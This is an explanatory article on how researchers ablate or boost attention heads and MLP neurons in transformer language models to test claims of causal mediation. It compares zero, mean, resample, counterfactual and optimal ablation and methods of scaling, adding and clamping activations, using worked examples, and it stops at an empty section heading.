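# Ablation and activation-enhancement tests of attention heads and MLP neurons in transformers

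## Heads, neurons and the claim that a few of them mediate a behaviour

In these tests, a researcher switches off (ablation) or turns up (activation enhancement) a small part of a trained transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current language models. The researcher does this while the network runs and records what happens to some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The part can be an attention head, which carries information from one word to another, or a neuron in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one word at a time. The tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals how it produces its outputs. Researchers usually run them to support a claim that a few heads or neurons, out of a very large number, mediate the behaviour, meaning that they carry part of the causal influence of the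 input on the output.

### What one layer adds

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector is a list of 768 numbers and there are 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part, and each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for this running sum of the token's original vector and everything added so far. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

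Information moves between token positions only in the attention part. Each head first multiplies the stream at the receiving position and at every earlier position by a value matrix. It then takes a weighted average of the results, with weights that depend on how well a "query" vector from the receiving position matches a "key" vector from each source position. Finally, it multiplies this average, r, by an output matrix O and adds the result, Or, to the stream at the receiving position. For example, in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", if a head at the final "to" puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", the vector it adds there depends almost entirely on the stream at "Mary".

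Textbooks describe the last step as laying the averages of all the heads end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the same result, so the attention part adds O₁r₁ + O₂r₂ + O₃r₃ and so on. This makes "removing a head" a well-defined operation, because deleting O₃r₃ leaves the contributions of the other heads in that layer unchanged. The contributions of heads in later layers may still change, since their input has changed.

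The MLP output splits up in the same way. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) writes it as m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …, with one term per neuron. Each neuron's write vector w is fixed after training, and its activation m is a number that depends on the input. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer, or 36,864 in all. Because the unembedding is linear, each write vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, and the activation sets by how much. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", but most promote less coherent sets of tokens. In the same paper, graduate students looked for patterns in the top 30 tokens of sampled GPT-2 write vectors and could tie 37% of those tokens to some concept, against 16% for random vectors.

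In GPT-2 the activation comes from one comparison between the stream and an input vector, and a negative match leaves it close to zero. Newer models use gated neurons, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined in 12 models of the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. A gated neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and in most of these models its activation is

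m = Swish(g·x) × (u·x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and x is the rescaled stream. (Gemma uses a slightly different curve in place of Swish.) With g·x = 3 and u·x = 2 the activation is about 5.7; with u·x = −2 it is about −5.7. So the same neuron adds its write vector on some inputs and subtracts it on others. "Turning it up" is therefore ambiguous. Doubling the activation strengthens whatever the neuron was doing, while fixing it at a high positive value may reverse it.

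People hope to trace a behaviour to a short list of heads and neurons because models contain so many of them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons, in five models of two to four billion parameters. From here on, "component" means one attention head or one MLP neuron.

### A behaviour as a score, an intervention as an overwrite

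To test whether a component matters for a behaviour, researchers first need to measure the behaviour. They can use accuracy on a set of questions, but it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. The logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, also registers smaller changes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* on sentences like the one about Mary and John, which ends "gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary" rather than "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. On a sentence with exactly that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because many words other than the two names can follow "gave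 a drink to".

A second advantage of the logit difference is that it is a sum in which each component at the last token position has its own term. This is because, apart from the final rescaling, logits are a linear function of the residual stream, which is itself a sum.

An intervention replaces a chosen component's output with another value as the model processes a prompt, and every later layer computes as usual on the altered stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this in the notation of causal inference as do(Z = z′), meaning that the constant z′ replaces the function that normally produces Z. They also note that this setting is more favourable than most causal research because the experimenter knows the whole causal graph, down to each parameter, and can inspect every variable. A researcher can also run the same prompt with and without the intervention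 as often as needed, whereas a doctor cannot both give the same patient a drug and withhold it.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

An input X can affect a score Y directly (X → Y) and through a component Z (X → Z → Y). *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives a medical example. A drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease.

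Now put in numbers. X changes from 0 to 1, Z always equals 2X, and Y equals X + 3Z.

- The total effect is the whole change in Y, from 0 to 7.
- For the direct effect, set X to 1 but hold Z at 0, its old value. Y rises to 1.
- For the indirect effect, leave X at 0 and set Z to 2, the value it would have had if X had changed. Y rises to 6.

The indirect effect measures mediation. Here it accounts for six sevenths of the total effect, and the direct effect makes up the rest. The two always add up to the total in a linear system, but they need not in other systems. If Y equals X times Z, for example, the total effect is 2, yet the direct and indirect effects are both zero, because changing X or Z alone leaves Y unchanged. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works for that patient only with aspirin. Transformers contain many such products, as in gated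 neurons, so a component can matter to a behaviour and show no indirect effect when a researcher tests it alone.

Interpretability papers also use these three terms for the effects of changing a component rather than the input. McGrath and colleagues define a component's total effect as the change in the score when they overwrite the component and let everything downstream respond, which is what an ablation measures. The direct effect is the change when they hold all other components at their original values, and it equals the component's own term in the score. The indirect effect travels through later components. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and its output also leads a later head to add 1. Removing the first head lowers the logit difference by 3, of which 2 is direct and 1 indirect. If the later head adds more when the first is missing, the ablation understates the first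 head's own contribution. A head at an early word in the sentence has no direct effect, because its output can reach the final position only through another head. In what follows, "direct effect" refers to changing a component, while "mediation" still refers to carrying the effect of a change in the input.

### Two early studies

Attention heads first attracted interest because their weights are easy to plot. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts how researchers treated plots of these weights as explanations until others showed that very different attention patterns could give identical predictions. Because of that finding, the field moved from inspecting heads to removing them.

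Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, systematically tested the heads of an English-to-French translation model by setting the output of one head at a time to zero. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, which processes the English sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and 4 of those removals improved it. The full model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and no single removal in the encoder lowered the score by more than 0.53 points. They then kept just one head in a layer and removed the other fifteen. Translation quality held up for most layers, but the score fell by 13.56 points when they did this to the last layer of attention from the French side to the English.

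Michel and colleagues also removed heads from across the whole model at once. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model, and 40% in a BERT model tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, before performance noticeably suffered. Performance fell steeply when they removed more. They interpreted their single-head result to mean that a head whose removal changes little is redundant *given the rest of the model*. Such a head may still do something, and the steep fall shows that removing many of these heads together can badly harm performance.

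A year later, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit that work with popularising causal methods for language models, although a few groups had forced neurons on or off before. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect was the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a component's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave the component the value it would have had with "man".

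One test of attention heads used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations, and swapped "she" for "he". Altering ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads together matched the effect of altering all 144. Results like this made it credible that a few heads mediate a behaviour, but this one is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, so the match partly reflects contributions that cancel and does not show that the remaining 134 heads contribute nothing.

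Vig and colleagues found that about 4% of neurons were enough to match the effect of all of them, but these were single entries of a layer's output vector, not MLP neurons in the sense above. Altering all neurons at once in GPT-2 small gave an effect of 112.3, while the separate effects summed to only 4.0, and Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons act in synergy. Part of that gap may arise because their score is a ratio, so separate effects on it multiply. For example, a thousand neurons that each raise the score by 0.5% would together multiply it by about 147, though their separate effects sum to 5. Vig and colleagues report that their findings hold under other measures of bias, but many later studies prefer logits because independent contributions to a logit add.

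### The inference and its premises

Neither study boosted the components it had identified. Later studies often both ablate and boost components, and the combined argument has a fairly standard form. Let S be a set of components and B a behaviour with a score.

1. Removing S weakens B.
2. Boosting S strengthens B.
3. Comparable sets, of the same size and type and from the same layers, do neither.
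4. Other behaviours are largely unaffected when S is removed or boosted.

Therefore, S mediates B.

*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports results close to the full pattern in three models that take sound as input. Amplifying the neurons that the researchers had earlier deactivated for a given emotion raised accuracy on that emotion by about 2 to 3 percentage points and left recognition of other emotions about the same on average. Amplifying random neurons had almost no effect. The gains are small, but the study includes the comparisons that premises 3 and 4 require.

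Those two premises are needed because premise 1 is easy to satisfy. Li and Subramani observe that removing any set of components takes away some of the network's capacity, so even removing irrelevant ones should lower the score. This is why the comparison with random sets is included. They also observe that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. A comparison with random sets will not reveal this, so scores on other tasks are needed too. Premise 2 adds further evidence because damage can break a behaviour in many ways, whereas an increase in the right direction is harder to get by accident. Some studies combine enhancement and suppression in one design. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) describes fixing the neurons for a target concept at the 99th percentile of their usual activity and those for a concept to be suppressed at the 1st. If both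 changes happen in the same run, though, a shift in the output cannot be credited to the boost alone.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion may be false. Mediation means that differences between inputs affect the output through S. But a component might produce the same output for every input, and later layers might rely on that constant. Removing the component would then weaken the behaviour, even though it carries no information about the input. Whether a test can distinguish such a component from a real mediator depends on what the researcher substitutes for the removed output. The premises also set no thresholds for "weakens" and "largely unaffected", so two researchers with the same data can choose different ones.

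People often conclude more than mediation from the premises, for example that S is the *only* site of the behaviour. The premises don't cover components outside S, except the few that happened to be in a comparison set. If two heads each suffice for a task, testing either one alone shows no effect, and testing a third head that both depend on may seem to explain the behaviour completely.

The tests also don't show that S *computes* B. Heads move information, and a head that carries "Mary" to the end of the sentence will pass every test on the list, including a boost. Other components may have determined that the answer is Mary and not John, and affected the score only through this head.

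The strongest conclusion is that a set S of heads or neurons, or its counterpart, does the same thing in every model. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a similar claim. It reports ablations of the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in six models. Ablating the neurons selected for language tasks cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. These figures are averages over the six models, so they could hide a model that behaves differently. Vig and colleagues had already found that results can differ between models. Gender bias was concentrated in a few heads in GPT-2 and in two other models that predict text from left to right. In BERT, which fills in blanks, whether they found this concentration depended on how they scored the candidate answers.

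## Ablation: what is removed and what replaces it

A researcher can't remove a component from a transformer without putting something in its place, because every later layer requires a complete vector as input. Deleting a head's term from the residual stream is equivalent to keeping the head and having it add a vector of zeros. Li and Subramani call zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for later layers. An ablation therefore discards the component's real output and inserts a substitute, and the change in the score reflects both.

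### Five substitutes

Let a(x) be the component's output on input x. For a head this is a vector, and for an MLP neuron it is the activation.

| Method | What replaces a(x) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How well does the model do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | E[a(X′)], the average over a set of reference inputs | How well does it do if the component adds its typical output every time? |
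| Resample | a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random | What happens if the output belongs to an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π(x) is a copy of x with one key detail changed | Does the component's response to that detail matter? |
| Optimal | a*, the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | How well could the model do with no information from the component? |

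In the last row, M(X) is the intact model's prediction, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. E stands for the average over inputs.

Mean ablation can test different things depending on the reference inputs. Suppose that on every sentence like the one about Mary and John, a head adds a vector that favours names over other words. An average over such sentences keeps that vector, so mean ablation tests only whether the head helps to pick the right name. An average over ordinary web text would mostly lack that vector, so mean ablation would also remove most of the head's preference for names.

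Counterfactual ablation is even narrower. For the Mary and John sentence, π(x) can change only the names, so the substitute still fits the sentence's length and grammar. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this a "partial" ablation because the substitute depends on x and may carry useful information about it. The other four methods are "total" ablations because their substitutes carry no information about x. Counterfactual ablation also requires someone to design a suitable π for each task, and some behaviours have no obvious near-identical prompt to compare with.

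Resampling avoids that work but gives noisy results. When McGrath and colleagues resampled whole layers, the direct effect fell to about zero on average but varied so much between draws that they recommend a fairly large sample.

### The average and the variation

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

A head's output on input x is the sum of its average output μ and its deviation from that average, δ(x). Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

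An example shows how much this can matter. Take a set of questions, half with the answer "yes" and half with the answer "no", and let the score be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Head A adds 5 to the score on "yes" questions and 3 on "no" questions, so its average is 4 and its variation is 1. Head B adds 2 on "yes" questions and −2 on "no" questions, so its average is 0 and its variation is 2. Assume that later components don't react. On a "yes" question, the score then falls by these amounts:

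| Method | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 2 |
| Mean | 1 | 2 |
| Resample (average over draws) | 1 | 2 |
| Counterfactual (a matching "no" question) | 2 | 4 |
| Optimal (squared-error loss) | 1 | 2 |

Zero ablation ranks head A first, while every other method ranks head B first. Head A adds more to the score, but four fifths of its contribution is a constant bias towards "yes", regardless of the question. Head B provides more information about which answer is right, so it is the better candidate for a claim of mediation.

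The misleading result comes partly from testing only "yes" questions. On a "no" question, zero-ablating head A removes 3 points of support for the wrong answer, which helps the model. Averaged over both kinds of question, the right answer's margin falls by 1 point, the same as under mean ablation. So a balanced set of prompts offers some protection against this error, at least when later layers respond linearly.

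The distinction between zero and mean ablation also applies to MLP neurons. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest, its mean activation is 0.05, so the two tests are nearly the same. They differ more for neurons that are active most of the time.

The choice between zero and mean ablation also matters for shrinking a model. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) worked backwards through GPT-2 small and permanently removed each component whose ablation barely changed the predictions. They could delete a component outright with zero ablation but had to leave a constant vector in its place with mean ablation. On a task of completing three-letter acronyms, they could remove only about 20% of the parameters (not counting the embeddings) with zero ablation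 before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation produced a model that was 33% smaller and made no errors on the validation set. It kept all the MLP layers but only 2 of the 144 attention heads, so a constant could evidently replace what most heads contributed to this task.

### How often the choice changes the result

Zero and mean ablation can give very different results, as in a small 2026 experiment that one person ran on a home graphics card. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The autoencoder is a second network that describes the residual stream as a combination of a few "features" out of many. The experimenter picked a feature that was active when a word appeared for the second time, then ablated the attention heads in the same layer one by one on 2,000 sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should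 continue with B. Zero-ablating head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, while mean-ablating it raised the activation by 7%.

The author had half drafted a write-up that presented head 3 as the source of the feature, but dropped that claim after the second test. The second test also has a weakness, because the author took the average over the same test sequences, all of which contained a repeated word. If head 3 adds much the same vector whenever a word recurs, the average may have preserved the signal that the test was meant to remove. Averaging over sequences without repeated words would have been a stronger check. The study covers one model and one layer, its effect sizes come from a single run, and it measured a feature rather than the model's behaviour. For another feature in the same layer, zero-ablating and mean-ablating head 6 each gave a drop of about 30%.

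In other cases, zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on these problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and by 36.3% with mean ablation. The difference is well within the variation between repeated runs.

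How much the effects of zero and mean ablation differ depends largely on the size of the mean activation, μ. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablated single entries of the residual stream in seven models to find which ones supported grammatical judgements. In models whose average activations were close to zero, the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. These units are neither heads nor MLP neurons, but the result is a reason for caution about treating the two methods as interchangeable in GPT-2 models, the smallest of which is the standard test case for studies of attention heads.

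Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted individual entries of head outputs in RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks. Most entries varied symmetrically around zero, while a minority centred on some other value or had two peaks. The researchers then ablated randomly chosen entries in four models and added their own method, "peak" ablation, which replaces each ablated entry with its most common value. With half of the entries ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. With resampling, it fell to between 18% and 27%, depending on the source of the random text.

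Resampling did much more damage there because thousands of entries brought in content from unrelated text at the same time. Resampling a single head does less damage. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), most heads have a direct effect close to zero on the right answer after resampling from unrelated text. We would expect this if most heads, like head B, give little constant push towards the answer.

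### The constant that costs least

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have done on a task without the component. They distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt performance. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component supplied about the input. "Spoofing" is harm caused by the substitute, which may lead later layers to process the input as if it were a different one, or may conflict with what other components supply and produce a state that never occurred in training.

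They illustrate the difference with a model that depends entirely on one component to choose between two labels. If that component's information is removed and later layers respond sensibly, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), is then about 0.69, which reflects how much the component contributed. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output from the opposite case, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss becomes infinite and no longer measures that contribution.

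Optimal ablation is meant to keep spoofing as low as possible by replacing a component's output with the least harmful constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component always outputs a, and let a* be the constant that minimizes g. Any total ablation replaces the output with a value A chosen independently of the input, so its average loss is the average of g(A). This average can't be lower than g(a*), so no total ablation can give a lower average loss than optimal ablation. Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which A is constant. Any loss above g(a*) must come from spoofing, because a* carries no more information about the input than the other substitutes do.

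a* has no formula, so researchers approximate it by training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes a typical procedure that starts from the component's mean on the task and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out data stops improving. The mean is a sensible starting point because, as Li and Janson show, it is already the best constant when later layers respond linearly and the loss is squared error, which is the case in the example of heads A and B.

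They compared the methods on the task of choosing between Mary and John in GPT-2 small, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 whole MLP layers in turn. They measured each method against counterfactual ablation with random new names, which they consider the best earlier measure where a good π exists.

| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Mean loss per component | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median) |
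|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, a better constant would have avoided about nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. Zero ablation's ranking of components also agrees least with the yardstick. Mean and resample ablation rank components about equally well, although resampling increases the loss more. In the last two rows, the mean loss under counterfactual ablation is more than eight times that under optimal ablation, but the medians are close, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap between the means.

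These correlations measure agreement with another method, not with a known truth, and come from one task in one small model. Optimal ablation also has limits, several of which Li and Janson state. If a component always supplies strong, exact information, any constant that replaces it will mislead later layers to some degree. Training may also find a constant that activates an otherwise unused mechanism for reaching the right answer, making the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The loss compares the ablated model with the intact one, not with the correct labels, so a component that regularly causes errors also counts as important.

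An optimal-ablation score is best read as a lower bound on a component's importance. A high score is strong evidence that the model uses the component's information about the input, while a score near zero shows only that some constant could replace the component's output and work almost as well on that task.

### The case against zero ablation, and for it

The usual objection to zero ablation is that it is off-distribution. A head's output is almost never exactly zero during training, so later layers are not trained to handle that case. A drop in the score may therefore result from later layers malfunctioning on unfamiliar input, which is little evidence of what the head does in ordinary use.

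This objection also applies, in part, to the other methods. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that replacing one coordinate of an internal state with a natural value can still give an unnatural state. For example, suppose all natural states lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural states, but replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Li and Janson argue that nearly every intervention on an internal component is off-distribution, because the other neurons in a layer almost determine each neuron's value.

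Both accounts focus on whether the unfamiliar state misleads the researcher. Grant and colleagues call a divergence "harmless" if it doesn't affect later layers and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use. A pernicious divergence may even change the output as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that keeps altered states closer to natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that the penalty reduces all divergence rather than targeting the pernicious kind, and tests detectors of pernicious divergence on cases where the truth is known.

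Researchers who still choose zero ablation usually want to answer a simpler question. Kadem and Zheng describe it as a clear test of whether a head is necessary, because it removes the head's contribution completely. Park and colleagues, who studied heads that appear when developers train models to reason, call it an "intentionally aggressive removal test". They also chose it because their mathematics problems varied too much in length and content for them to build a convincing reference average. In their pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean-ablating five heads linked to reasoning lowered the score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50, and mean-ablating five heads linked to the original model lowered it by about the same amount.

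That pilot could also mean that the two sets are about equally important. In the main experiments on the same model and competition, zero ablation did separate the two sets, but in the unexpected direction. The score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads. When Park and colleagues zeroed heads linked to trivia questions, the model scored zero on all four benchmarks, which looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of one skill. They treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

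Zero ablation is easier to justify in a model trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Li and Janson point out that later layers in such a model can learn to treat zero as "no information". But dropout also encourages the model to spread the same work over many components, which makes any one of them harder to single out.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reasonably uses mean ablation as its main test and zero ablation as a harsher check. If both cause a large drop, the model depends on how the component responds to the input. If only zero ablation does, the drop probably comes from losing the component's constant output, and premise 1 of the inference gives little support for mediation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the two as different doses of one intervention, which is another reason to report more than one.

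### Where to intervene, and on how much

A head produces an output at every token position, so a researcher must also decide where to ablate it. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues made two different choices in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (October 2026). They gave five models a short record with a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. To screen heads, they zeroed each one at every position, because otherwise a head could still affect the answer through what it adds at an early word. For a follow-up test, they replaced head outputs only at the final position, where the model produces the answer, because this test swaps in one specific vector from another prompt.

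Ablating a head at every position tests whether the model needs it anywhere in the prompt, including for reading the question. Ablating it only at the last position tests what it adds where the answer appears, and misses a head that acts at "Mary" or "John". In the follow-up test, replacing all the selected heads at the final position lowered the log-probability of the right address or domain name by 0.103 in one model (about a 10% drop in probability) and by 0.020 or less in the other four. Kadir and colleagues point out that several models already gave the answer a probability close to 1, so a moderate change in the logits would barely change its log-probability. The test also left the heads' outputs at earlier positions unchanged.

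The first position often needs separate treatment. Many models begin every text with the same marker token, and heads may attend to it when nothing else in the text is relevant. Li and Janson leave the output at this position unchanged because it is identical for every input and so carries no information. For mean ablation, they compute a separate average at each position. If prompts differ in length and only one reaches the last position, the average there is just that prompt's own output. They avoid this problem by pooling the later positions.

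Researchers can also ablate a head's attention pattern, the weights that determine which positions it reads from, instead of its output. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes replacing these weights with equal ones, so that a head with ten positions available gives each a weight of one tenth. The head then still adds a plain average of what it would have copied from those positions. This tests whether it matters which positions the head reads from, whereas ablating the output also removes what the head copies. In 180 small models with two or three layers, replacing the pattern with equal weights led to the same conclusions as replacing it with its average over the dataset.

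When the target is a head's output, it also matters where in the code the ablation is applied. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports zeroing heads just before the layer's output matrix, where each head still has its own block of numbers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) demonstrates that zeroing a block after that matrix does not isolate one head, because the matrix mixes the heads together.

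Researchers can ablate components one at a time or as a set. Optimal ablation is harder with sets because the best constant for one head depends on which others are missing. Li and Janson consider it impractical to retrain the constants for every candidate set. Testing heads individually or together also affects which ones a study identifies. Kadir and colleagues first selected 20 heads in each model from tests of single heads. They then built a second list by removing heads cumulatively, each time adding the one that caused the largest further drop. Removing the heads on either list was equally damaging, but the lists had only three to five heads in common.

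## Activation enhancement: scaling, adding and clamping

Zero ablation multiplies a component's output by 0. Multiplying it by 2 or 5 instead enhances the component, so that it contributes more of whatever it was already contributing. Premise 2, that boosting S strengthens B, rests on tests like this. Researchers also boost components by adding to their activations or clamping them, and the choice of method can affect whether a neuron seems to support or oppose a behaviour.

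### Three ways to turn a neuron up

A neuron with activation m and write vector w adds mw to the residual stream. A researcher can boost it by

- scaling, which multiplies the activation by α, so the neuron adds αmw
- adding, which puts an extra cw into the stream whatever the neuron is doing, for a total of (m + c)w
- clamping, which fixes the activation at a high value M, so the neuron adds Mw on every input.

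The table shows the total contribution, in multiples of w, for α = 3, c = 6 and M = 6.

| Activation before the boost | Scaling | Adding | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| −2 | −6 | 4 | 6 |

Scaling has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero and little effect on one that is only slightly active. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the gated neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that they exert most of their influence at extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. So if scaling a neuron changes nothing, that is weak evidence that the neuron has no role, unless the prompts made it fire strongly.

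Scaling up an activation also makes a negative activation more negative. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" through negative activations, so it adds a negative multiple of w. It does this in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Tripling the neuron's activation should strengthen "John", while adding w or clamping the neuron at a high positive value should make "John" less likely. A researcher who tried only the positive direction could conclude that the neuron suppresses the name.

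Clamping can lower a neuron's activation, as in the row that starts at 8. It also makes the neuron's output the same on every input, as mean and optimal ablation do, except that the constant is unusually high. A clamp therefore both removes the neuron's information about the input and pushes the stream along w, so the change in the score combines the two effects.

Adding keeps the neuron's own variation but ignores the conditions under which it normally fires. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add a steering vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour. In a neuron, the gate is the activation, which sets when the write vector w is added and how strongly. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without training anything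 or labelling examples. The write vectors of these neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. This makes neurons useful for control, but later layers receive only the sum, so they would respond the same way to an identical vector from any other source. Adding w therefore tests what later layers do with that direction, but not whether the neuron supplies it when the behaviour normally occurs.

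An attention head has no fixed write vector. Scaling works as before, but to add to a head's output or clamp it, the researcher must first choose a vector, usually from the head's average outputs on two contrasting sets of prompts.

Scaling and zero ablation can give the same information about a component. If later layers respond linearly, multiplying a component by α changes the score by α − 1 times the component's contribution, so doubling it gives the zero-ablation result with the sign reversed. Head A, for example, adds 5 points to the score for "yes" on "yes" questions and 3 on "no" questions. On a "yes" question, zeroing the head lowers the score by 5 points and doubling it raises the score by 5. These results appear to support both premises 1 and 2, but they measure the same 5-point contribution, most of which is the head's constant bias towards "yes". On "no" questions, doubling the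 head makes the answers worse because it adds another 3 points to the score for "yes". Scaling only the deviation from the average, so that the head outputs μ + αδ(x), would avoid this error.

### How a large push shrinks everything else

Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it, and the model rescales it again before computing the logits. Adding a large vector therefore also changes the size of the other contributions to the stream. Suppose the stream has length 100 and a researcher adds a vector of length 125 at right angles to it. The new length is √(100² + 125²), or about 160. Rescaling to 100 multiplies everything in the stream by 0.62, so every other contribution shrinks by 38%.

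If the added vector is s times as long as the residual stream, normalization shrinks the other contributions to 1/√(1 + s²) of their former size and gives the added vector s/√(1 + s²) of the standard length.

| Push, relative to the stream | Push after rescaling | Every other contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

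This arithmetic leaves out the learned weights that models apply when they rescale. Assuming a right angle is reasonable for most pushes, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

GPT-2 small's mean logit difference between "Mary" and "John" was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream just before the final layer normalization. The vector is perpendicular to the residual stream vector, 1.25 times as long, and unrelated to names. Normalization then shrinks the logit difference to about 2.2, which makes "Mary" about 9 times as probable. Any vector with these properties would have the same effect, so the drop is not evidence that the enhanced component works against the right name.

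The table also shows that very strong pushes are uninformative because, past a certain point, strengthening a component mostly shrinks the others. Going from 1.25 to 4 raises the push from 0.78 to 0.97, a gain of about a quarter, while the rest of the stream loses more than 60% of its remaining size.

### Reading a dose-response curve

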